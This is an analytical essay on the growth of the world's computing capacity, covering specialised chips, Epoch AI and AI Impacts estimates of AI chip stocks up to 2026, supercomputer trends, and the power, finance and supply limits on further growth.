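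By a rough count, each SHA-256 hash takes about 4,000 additions, shifts and logical operations on whole numbers. If an inventory counted mining chips the way Hilbert and López counted graphics chips, and treated each of these operations as one instruction, it would put the Bitcoin network at 4.2 × 10^24 instructions per second, about 21,000 times the world total for 2007. Counting Bitcoin alone, the world's capacity would have grown by at least 69% a year since 2007, even though none of this hardware can run a neural network.

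In his 2014 notes, Naik warned that existing ASICs and FPGAs "can't really be repurposed" and so would be of little help with new tasks. This was true of mining chips but not of FPGAs, whose logic can be rewired, and researchers soon configured them to run AlexNet and VGG-16. Naik treated all application-specific hardware as ASICs, so his warning also covered graphics chips. It was correct for most of the graphics chips already in people's PCs, but later ones became the main hardware for AI.

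Mining companies can use their existing power supply for AI, but they need new machines to do so. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have signed AI data-centre agreements worth billions of dollars.

### The accelerator wall

Specialised chips cannot keep improving indefinitely if their progress depends on better transistors. To find out how much it does, Fuchs and Wentzlaff split the improvement between any two chips into two factors:

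improvement = gain from transistors × specialisation return

They estimated the first factor, which covers the number, speed and power use of the transistors, from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The specialisation return is what remains, including the effect of a better circuit design or algorithm.

Between late 2012 and 2016, Bitcoin ASICs improved 510-fold in hashes per square millimetre. Transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves a specialisation return of only 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, 92% of the improvement came from transistors. The other cases are similar, though neural networks are a partial exception. The last column of the table gives the further improvement that Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected from 5-nanometre transistors, which they assumed would be the last generation.

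| Task and chip | Improvement in performance | Specialisation return | Further improvement expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, ASICs | about 600× | about 2× | 2–20× |
| Video decoding, ASICs | 64× | below 1× for the best chips | 3–130× |
| Games, GPUs | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× |
| AlexNet and VGG-16, FPGAs | 9–24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× |

The Bitcoin row covers a wider set of ASICs than the 510-fold comparison. Switching from one kind of chip to another, such as from an FPGA to an ASIC, gave a large one-time boost. After that, designers found few new ways to arrange the same fixed calculation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff use the term "accelerator wall" for the point at which both transistors and designs stop improving.

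Their method somewhat overstates the contribution of transistors, because CPU designers had the same transistors in those years and got much less out of them. The specialisation return is a remainder, so it also includes any error in the estimate for transistors.

### Shorter numbers and better designs

In a post for the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff write that the returns from specialisation were still improving in deep learning, unlike those in mining, graphics and video.

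Much of the later gain came from shorter number formats. Multipliers for short numbers need far fewer transistors, so a chip can hold more multipliers. Jouppi and colleagues report that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. In data on 47 AI chips released up to 2023, Epoch AI finds that the average chip is about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. The H100 is 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, and 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers.

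These factors include the effect of circuits for multiplying whole matrices, which the chips use only with certain formats. Ordinary 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate. But this gain is also limited, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. Training often needs formats with more bits than inference does to keep the network accurate.

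Memory also remains a limit, as it was for the graphics cards of the early 2000s. Epoch AI finds that memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years. At these rates, the number of operations a chip can perform for each byte it fetches rises nearly fourfold in ten years.

Dally and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect algorithms to change along with the chips. For example, their EIE accelerator skips a neural network's many zero weights and stores the others as 4-bit codes. This makes the network about 30 times smaller, so most networks fit in the chip's own memory, which takes about a hundredth as much energy to access as off-chip memory. On a CPU, the extra work of unpacking the data would cancel most of the benefit.

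They also argue that a specialised chip need not be limited to one task. In their gene-alignment example, adding one suitable instruction to the GPU would make it as efficient as the custom chip. Nvidia did much the same for AI when it added a matrix instruction to its Volta chip.

Nvidia's recent chips offer some support to both sides. By the company's specifications, the B200, which customers installed in large numbers in 2025, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 2.3 times as many as the H100. But it has two large pieces of silicon instead of one, so each piece is only about 14% faster than the H100. With 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support, the B200 reaches about 9 × 10^15 operations per second, 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit peak. Nvidia says Rubin, the successor it presented in January 2026, has 3.5 times the B200's speed in 4-bit training and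 1.6 times as many transistors. The extra transistors explain less than half of that gain, so AI chips had not reached the wall at the 5-nanometre generation.

### The effect on general-purpose chips

Thompson and Spanuth worry more about how specialised chips affect CPUs than about specialised chips reaching a limit. When users with suitable tasks switch to specialised chips, CPU makers lose part of the revenue that pays for the next generation of CPUs. CPUs then improve more slowly, which leads more users to switch.

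The users who can switch to specialised chips have calculations that run in parallel, follow a regular pattern, need little access to memory and tolerate low precision. They also need enough demand to pay for a chip design. Thompson and Spanuth find that supercomputers with specialised processors have improved their calculations per watt almost five times as fast as those without. They describe users who can't switch as stuck in a "slow lane", with processors that improve more slowly.

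Thompson and Spanuth also pointed to the cost of manufacturing. A new factory cost about $7 billion, and of the 25 companies that made the most advanced chips around 2000, only three were still investing enough to keep up. If the trend continued, only one manufacturer would be left sometime between 2026 and 2032. Thompson and Spanuth did not expect this, and used the projection to argue that manufacturers would have to slow down.

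The AI boom has weakened the manufacturing argument in "The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology", which predicted that specialised chips would use older production technology and so reduce demand for the newest factories. AI chips sell in such numbers, and at such prices, that they help to pay for those factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, also makes CPUs for PCs and servers, which benefit from the same advances in production.

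However, better transistors do not speed up CPUs as much as they once did, and programs that must run one step at a time still depend on CPUs. This slowdown barely affects the world's total compute, because general-purpose computers contributed only 3% of it even in 2007. The total can double without speeding up a program that cannot run on a GPU.

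## Counting AI chips, 2023 to 2026

Two later counts cover years after the 1986–2007 inventory, but both include a narrower range of hardware. In April 2023 AI Impacts estimated the capacity of all GPUs and TPUs from spending on them. Epoch AI counts only AI chips, mostly from sellers' revenues. AI Impacts' total is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s for early 2023, and Epoch AI's is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s for the end of 2025. The two totals cover different hardware and use different number formats, so the fivefold difference between them doesn't measure growth.

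### All GPUs and TPUs in early 2023

AI Impacts added up the GPUs bought in each year since 2010:

capacity = Σ (spending in the year × FLOP/s per dollar × share of that year's GPUs still working)

AI Impacts took spending from market research firms' estimates for 2017 to 2022, and FLOP/s per dollar from Epoch AI's price-performance trends for 32-bit numbers. It found little evidence on how long GPUs last and calls this part of its estimate highly speculative. Its best guess is that GPU lifespans are normally distributed with a mean of six years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so 98% of GPUs would still work after three years, half after six and 2% after nine.

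| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before 2017 | Exponential growth | Slow linear growth | Constant from 2010 |
| Spending in 2023 | Same as 2022 | Fast linear growth | Exponential growth |
| FLOP/s per dollar | Trend for machine-learning GPUs | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for the best-value GPUs |
| Average GPU lifetime | 3 years | 6 years | All GPUs since 2010 survive |
| GPUs (32-bit FLOP/s) | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |
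| TPUs (16-bit FLOP/s) | 9.0 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^19 |
| Total | 1.41 × 10^21 | 3.98 × 10^21 | 7.77 × 10^21 |

The low estimate combines several pessimistic assumptions and the high estimate several optimistic ones, so the range is not a statistical confidence interval. It also does not account for errors in the market reports, whose details are behind paywalls. One report's sample includes revenue from integrated GPUs, which are built into other chips, and even from Apple's GPUs, which Apple sells only in its own devices. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the reports cover most GPUs. If they cover only separately sold cards, AI Impacts' total could be far too low.

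The TPU estimate is the least reliable, but it hardly affects the total. Google had published the capacity of only one TPU data centre, in Oklahoma, so AI Impacts assumed that all seven Google data centres offering TPUs for rent had the same number. Epoch AI later estimated that Google received about 185,000 TPU v4 chips between November 2022 and March 2023. At 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, these chips alone had a capacity of 5.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s, well above AI Impacts' best guess for all TPUs. Tripling that guess would still raise the total by only 1.5%.

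AI Impacts checked whether its total was plausible by comparing it with the training of PaLM, a Google language model. The training took 2.56 × 10^24 operations over 64 days, or about 4.6 × 10^17 per second, which is 0.01% of the estimated world capacity. This is a weak test, because 0.1% or 0.001% would have seemed plausible too.

In December 2024 AI Impacts added a warning that its figures probably describe peak rather than typical performance. That makes them unsuitable for estimating how much work the GPUs could do in practice. This limitation matters less for a comparison with the 2007 total, which probably relies on peak ratings too.

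AI chips accounted for very little of AI Impacts' total of 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia's AI chips, puts their combined capacity in the first quarter of 2023 at 9.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The size of that figure suggests that the series uses 16-bit ratings. Dividing it by eight, the average ratio of 16-bit to 32-bit ratings, gives roughly 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 32-bit terms, or 3% of the total. Nearly all the rest must have been graphics chips in PCs and other consumer devices.

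### Estimating chip sales from revenue

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks the largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It has since added the Chinese company Cambricon. Most of these companies do not publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers the numbers.

For Nvidia, it divides the revenue from each type of chip by an estimated average price, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 cost $33,000 to $42,000. Using a price near the middle gives

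$11 billion / $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips

A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so these chips add about 750,000 H100-equivalents. Depending on the price, the number of chips would range from 262,000 to 333,000.

Epoch AI uses different methods for the other companies. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings. It estimates the price of a TPU from the chip's production cost. Its Amazon figures rely on a sales number that Amazon disclosed for one chip and on indirect evidence from data centres and analysts. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

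Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia can be checked against the total sales up to October 2025 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed. Outside China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips. (Huang said 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is 10.7 million and Nvidia's is 11.6 million, so the model is about 7% too low. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI took Huang's figures into account when it chose its Hopper prices. Still, it makes a large error unlikely in the estimate for Nvidia, which supplies about two thirds of the capacity.

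Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for individual chips and quarters run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Some of the errors in these estimates should cancel out in the total, but not errors such as a price estimate that is too high for several quarters in a row.

The published totals differ mainly because they refer to different dates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the first release to 8 January. That release put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The quarterly data from later that month add up to 16.5 million by the end of September 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold chips worth 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It assumed chips take three months to go into operation, so about 16 million were running by then.

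The number of physical chips sold by late 2025 was also roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It matches the total in H100-equivalents only by coincidence, since large chips such as the B200 count for more than one H100-equivalent and Google's small TPU v5e counts for only a fifth of one.

### Growth of sales and growth of the stock

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). The number comes from a trend fitted to the capacity sold in each quarter, so it describes growth in additions, although the wording suggests growth of the total stock.

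The following table shows both kinds of growth, in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures up to 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, and the last row uses its later total of 20 million.

| Year | Sold during the year | Growth of sales | Total sold since 2022 | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | | 0.28 | |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 4.6× | 1.57 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1× | 6.9 | 4.4× |
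| 2025 | 13.1 | 2.5× | 20 | 2.9× |

The last column overstates the growth of the stock, because the count begins in 2022 and leaves out older chips. According to the older series, Nvidia's AI chips had a capacity of about 0.33 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2021. Including these chips lowers the growth estimate for 2023 from 5.6-fold to about 3.1-fold, and for 2024 from 4.4-fold to 3.8-fold. It makes almost no difference for 2025.

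Ignoring scrapped chips has a similarly small effect now. Even if owners had thrown away every chip sold before 2024, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower. GPU lifetimes mattered much more in AI Impacts' count because a larger share of the GPUs in it were several years old.

Sales growth slowed after 2023. Companies sold 0.09 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022, 0.53 million a year later (5.9 times as many) and 1.9 million a year after that (3.6 times as many). Sales reached 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, which is growth of about 2.6-fold a year since the end of 2024.

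Some of the growth in 2024 is an artefact, because Epoch AI's data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in that year. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect on the growth rate, because it put these companies' share of production in early 2024 at less than 10%. But in its own quarterly estimates, they made up 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of that year. For Nvidia and Google alone, sales in the last quarter of 2024 were 2.9 times those of a year earlier, compared with 3.6 times for all five companies. From the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, total sales grew 3.4-fold a year and Nvidia's grew 2.9-fold. The published rate of 3.3-fold a year may therefore be a few tenths too high, which is within its confidence interval.

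Epoch AI revised its account of the trend in October 2026. It now finds that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The new rate is compatible with the old one, which includes the 2023 surge in its average.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, partly because the newer chips were more powerful.

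The stock can keep growing quickly even if sales stop growing. The table below starts from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 13.1 million were sold that year.

| Sales in 2026 compared with 2025 | Sold in 2026 (millions) | Stock at the end of 2026 (millions) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as high | 33 | 53 | 2.6× |
| The same | 13 | 33 | 1.7× |
| Half as high | 7 | 27 | 1.3× |

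The first row extrapolates Epoch AI's current trend. It is consistent with *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026), which puts the growth of AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold over one year. The paper also finds that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. Operations per second don't capture all of this improvement, because running a model also depends on memory and on how quickly the chips exchange data. Chip sales measured in H100-equivalents therefore understate progress for this kind of work.

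### Connecting the new counts to the 2007 total

Hilbert and López's total for 2007 was 1.96 × 10^20 instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, and the period runs from the end of 2007 to the first quarter of 2023, AI Impacts' best guess implies annual growth of

(3.98 × 10^21 / 1.96 × 10^20)^(1/15.25) − 1 = 20.3^(1/15.25) − 1 ≈ 22%

AI chips totaled 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, their combined capacity was 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is 102 times the 2007 total, which works out to growth of 29% a year over 18 years. Counting only the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation gives 28% a year.

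| Count | Capacity (FLOP/s) | Annual growth since 2007 | How many times larger the total would be at 86% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and TPUs, early 2023, low | 1.41 × 10^21 | 14% | 1,800 |
| GPUs and TPUs, early 2023, best guess | 3.98 × 10^21 | 22% | 630 |
| GPUs and TPUs, early 2023, high | 7.77 × 10^21 | 27% | 320 |
| AI chips, end of 2025 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 29% | 700 |

If the world total had grown 86% a year, it would have reached 1.4 × 10^25 by the end of 2025, equal to the 16-bit capacity of 14 billion H100s. The discrepancy is far larger than the error range of either count.

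The growth rates in the table are much less certain than the conclusion that growth fell short of 86%, because they compare a total for all kinds of devices with totals for GPUs or AI chips alone, in different units. The number format affects the result for AI chips most, as the next table shows. That table applies the H100's speed in each format to the whole stock, which is only roughly right for other companies' chips.

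| Number format | Capacity of AI chips, end of 2025 (FLOP/s) | Compared with the 2007 total | Annual growth since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^21 | 7× | 11% |
| 16-bit | 2.0 × 10^22 | 102× | 29% |
| 8-bit | 4.0 × 10^22 | 202× | 34% |

Epoch AI notes that the choice of number format rarely affects comparisons between AI chips. It matters here because AI chips are much slower with 32-bit numbers.

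32-bit performance is the best measure for comparisons with 2007, because programmable graphics cards then worked with 32-bit numbers. By that measure, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had a third of the capacity that AI Impacts estimated for the world's GPUs almost three years earlier. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures are more relevant to AI developers, who rarely need 32-bit precision, but part of the growth in those figures since 2007 comes from less precise arithmetic.

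The 2007 total may also be several times too high in FLOP/s. If it is ten times too high, the average growth from the corrected total to the 16-bit capacity of AI chips is 47% a year instead of 29%. Projecting the corrected total forward at 86% a year would give about 70 times the capacity of AI chips instead of 700 times.

### How much the missing devices could add

Epoch AI's count leaves out gaming GPUs, self-driving car chips, phones, ordinary PCs and servers, and the microcontrollers in cars and appliances. A world total comparable to the 2007 total would have to include them all. Nobody has counted them the way Epoch AI counts AI chips, but a generous guess for each group shows how far they could narrow the gap.

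Subtracting Nvidia's AI chips from AI Impacts' estimate leaves about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s for other GPUs in early 2023. If that capacity has since grown by 33% a year, as fast as GPU price-performance, it reached 8.4 × 10^21 by the end of 2025. One can assume that the capacity of general-purpose computers, including phones, kept growing at its old rate of 61% a year from 6.4 × 10^18 in 2007. The capacity of microcontrollers and signal processors was about 5.7 × 10^18 in 2007 and had been growing by about 57% a year.

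| Hardware included | Capacity added | Running total | How many times larger the total would be at 86% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (16-bit) | 2.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 700 |
| Other GPUs | 0.8 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 490 |
| General-purpose computers | 3.4 × 10^22 | 6.2 × 10^22 | 220 |
| Microcontrollers and signal processors | 1.9 × 10^22 | 8.1 × 10^22 | 170 |

The last two rows are almost certainly too high, given the slowdown in CPUs. Even so, the projection remains 170 times too large, and the world total would have grown by only about 40% a year.

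The market reports that AI Impacts used may leave out the graphics chips in phones, but including them wouldn't change the result much. Five billion phones with 10^12 FLOP/s each, a purely illustrative figure, would add 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a quarter of the 16-bit capacity of AI chips.

Bitcoin mining chips are the only omitted hardware that could bring the world total close to the projection. Counting their hash calculations as instructions, as above, adds about 4.5 × 10^24 instructions per second at the record difficulty of late 2025. The total would then be within a factor of about three of the projection, though the added capacity can only be used for mining.

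### AI chips compared with specialised hardware before 2007

Although total capacity has grown much more slowly than the old trend, the capacity of AI chips alone is growing faster than that of application-specific hardware did before 2007.

| Hardware | Period | Annual growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| All application-specific hardware | 1986–2007 | 86% |
| All application-specific hardware | 2000–2007 | 100% |
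| Graphics processors | 1986–2007 | at least 107% |
| Nvidia's AI chips | since 2019 | about 130% |
| AI chips of all companies | 2025 | about 190% |

The rate for Nvidia is the 2.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found in its older series, which runs to the end of 2024. The last row covers a single year shortly after a surge in sales. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at about 150% a year.

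Graphics processors are a fairer comparison for AI chips than application-specific hardware as a whole, because they were also a single type of chip that started from a small base. The 86% figure also includes the slower growth of microcontrollers. AI chips still grew faster than graphics processors did, but by a smaller margin.

How much this speeds up the growth of the world's GPU capacity depends on AI chips' existing share of it, which varies with the number format. Suppose AI chips grow 2.6-fold in a year and all other GPUs grow by 33%. In 32-bit terms, AI chips had only about 14% of the combined capacity at the end of 2025, so the total would grow by 50%, well below the 1986–2007 growth rate. If other GPUs are twice as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, as Nvidia's Pascal chip was, AI chips had more than half of the combined 16-bit capacity, and the total would double, which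 is above the 1986–2007 rate.

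## From world capacity to the compute available for AI

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of 20 million H100s, about 16 million of which were running. Any single AI project gets only a small part of that. The number of operations it can perform is a product of five factors:

project compute = stock × share usable for AI × share one developer controls × utilisation × time

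With the stock in FLOP/s and the time in seconds, the result is a number of floating-point operations, which is how developers usually state the size of a training run.

### From the world's chips to one developer

AI developers can't use all the hardware in a world total. They can't use Bitcoin mining chips at all. Gaming cards can run small neural networks, but training a large one requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and cards in separate homes exchange data too slowly for that. By the rough estimate above, AI chips had a capacity of 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP/s at the end of 2025, and other GPUs had 0.8 × 10^22. The usable share of the world's GPU capacity was therefore about 70%, and it would be lower in a total that included phones, PCs and microcontrollers.

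A developer may control more or less AI compute than it owns. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, but they rent much of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading developers use, based on disclosed power capacity, financial filings and data-centre research.

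| Developer | Compute used in December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Share of the 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the running chips. If chips take six months to go into operation instead of three, only 12 million were running and the five used about half. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the rest probably goes to smaller language-model companies, image and video generation, biology and robotics, among others. Recommender systems, which pick the posts and advertisements people see on social media, also take a large share. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put them at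 about half of Meta's AI compute.

*Utilisation* is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches during a training run. Chips spend part of the run waiting for data from memory or from each other. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assume 40% utilisation in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Unlike the 6–9% for general-purpose computers, this figure does not reflect how many hours the hardware is in use.

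The full calculation for OpenAI follows. It includes an extra step because OpenAI used only about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the rest for inference.

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World GPU capacity, end of 2025 | | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| AI chips | 71% | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| Chips already running | 80% | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| OpenAI's share | 11% | 1.7 × 10^21 |
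| Research and training | 50% | 8.7 × 10^20 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^6 seconds | 2.7 × 10^27 operations |

### How much of the stock a training run needs

The calculation also works backwards, from a training run to the chips it needs. For 10^26 operations over 90 days at 40% utilisation:

10^26 / (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second

1.3 × 10^19 / 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 32,000 H100s

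That is 0.2% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running in early 2026. The figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic; a run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would need half as many chips. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. On the same assumptions, it would need 160,000 H100s, or 1% of the total.

Most of the apparent rise of about 17-fold in a training run's share of world capacity since PaLM comes from differences in method. AI Impacts' figure for PaLM, 0.01% of the world's GPU and TPU capacity in early 2023, in effect assumes 100% utilisation. At 40%, the share becomes 0.03%. The 2023 total also consisted mostly of consumer graphics chips that Google could not have used. Nvidia's AI chips alone had about 9.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the time, and PaLM needed 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 0.12% of that. Compared with AI chips only, PaLM's share was more than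 half that of the 10^26 run, even though the later run has 39 times as many operations.

Both examples suggest that the world's stock of chips does not currently limit the size of any one training run. Pilz and colleagues find the same for individual machines. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

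Developers nevertheless use the rest of their capacity. Anthropic could in principle have completed a run of 10^26 operations in two and a half days by using all its chips at 40% utilisation, but those chips also have to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went mostly to experiments and other research, rather than to the final training runs of released models.

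### Growth from better chips and from more chips

Pilz and his co-authors collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They count a system if it uses AI chips on a single campus and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when they started up.

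| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9× |
| Power | 2.0× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× |

The record holder's performance grew more slowly than this trend, by a factor of about 1.9 a year. In January 2019 the record holder was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Growth was probably slower because several systems from 2017 and 2018 were already well above the later trend line.

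The data cover only 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, and they cover governments better than companies. The study found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, which is more convincing because their newer systems are the most likely to be missing from the data. Companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to investment, with better AI products attracting users and money that paid for larger machines.

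Before 2007, by contrast, better devices accounted for about four fifths of the growth in application-specific capacity. The following table compares the two periods and includes the forecast from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of rapid AI progress.

| Hardware | Growth from better devices | Growth from more devices | Share of growth due to better devices |
|---|---|---|---|
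| Application-specific hardware, 1986–2007 | 1.63× | 1.14× | 79% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.6× | 50% |
| World stock of AI chips, forecast to 2027 | 1.35× | 1.65× | 37% |

Performance per device has been rising about as fast in the leading AI supercomputers as it did in specialised hardware before 2007, but the number of devices has been growing by 60% a year in these supercomputers, compared with 14% in the earlier hardware. Part of the recent improvement in performance per device comes from supercomputer owners choosing the best chips available. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI chips in general improved by only 38% a year in 16-bit performance and 28% in 32-bit performance.

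Sales data show a similar division. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. If the capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year, spending must grow by

2.5 / 1.49 − 1 ≈ 68% a year

This is close to the growth of about 70% a year in the capital spending of the largest cloud companies. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 56% of the growth in capacity sold and better performance per dollar for 44%. The 49% is an average of uneven growth: performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average would be different if the period ended just before a new generation of chips.

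Growth that depends on spending can stop sooner than growth that comes from better devices. Over four years, the number of devices rises 1.7-fold at 14% a year but 6.6-fold at 60%, and somebody has to pay for the chips, house them and supply them with electricity. Spending can also speed up suddenly, as it did in 2023, so the present trend is less stable than one driven by better devices.

### Limits in late 2026

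Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use. The developers' figures suggest a similar amount. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for 1.74 million H100-equivalents, about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 16 million H100-equivalents would need about 17 gigawatts.

Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint on the largest machines. If the trends of 2019–2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power. That is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. The machine's capacity would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, equal to that of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Companies can partly avoid the power constraint by splitting a training run among several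 sites.

Power constraints had not slowed the growth of the largest sites by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If capacity had grown 2.5-fold a year from Colossus in March 2025, it would have reached only about 0.9 million. Planned growth over the next few years looks slower. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, growth of about 2.2-fold a year, whereas the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than threefold a year.

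The supply of chips is tight too. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that customers were still asking for more. Memory is also scarce. The market research firm IDC said, in a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, that supply agreements and fixed AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. It expected shipments of both smartphones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall further in 2027. The supply of AI chips is therefore growing partly at the expense of general-purpose computers, which limits how much it adds to the world's total compute.

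Finance may be a harder limit. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world product. In June 2026 it projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep expanding after that, these companies as a group have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors. They can do this for some time, but only while lenders and investors expect the revenue to follow.

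Local opposition has become a further obstacle. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited by Political Wire. Opposition matters most in the United States because Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there. But a data centre rejected by one town may be built in another, so the votes are better evidence of delays and higher costs than of a limit on total compute.

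### Four years ahead

The choice of growth rate soon outweighs any error in the starting figure. The next table projects the early-2026 stock of 16 million H100-equivalents over four years at three rates: the current growth rate of chip sales, the 1986–2007 rate for application-specific hardware, and the 25% that AI Impacts considered the maximum for the years after 2007. The last column shows the share of the stock that the largest training run would need if it took 5 × 10^26 operations in early 2026 and grew fivefold a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports for leading language models since 2020. It again assumes a 90-day run at 40% utilisation.

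| Annual growth | Multiple after four years | Stock in early 2030 (million H100-equivalents) | Share needed for the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 39 | 625 | 16% |
| 86% | 12 | 190 | 52% |
| 25% | 2.4 | 39 | 260% |

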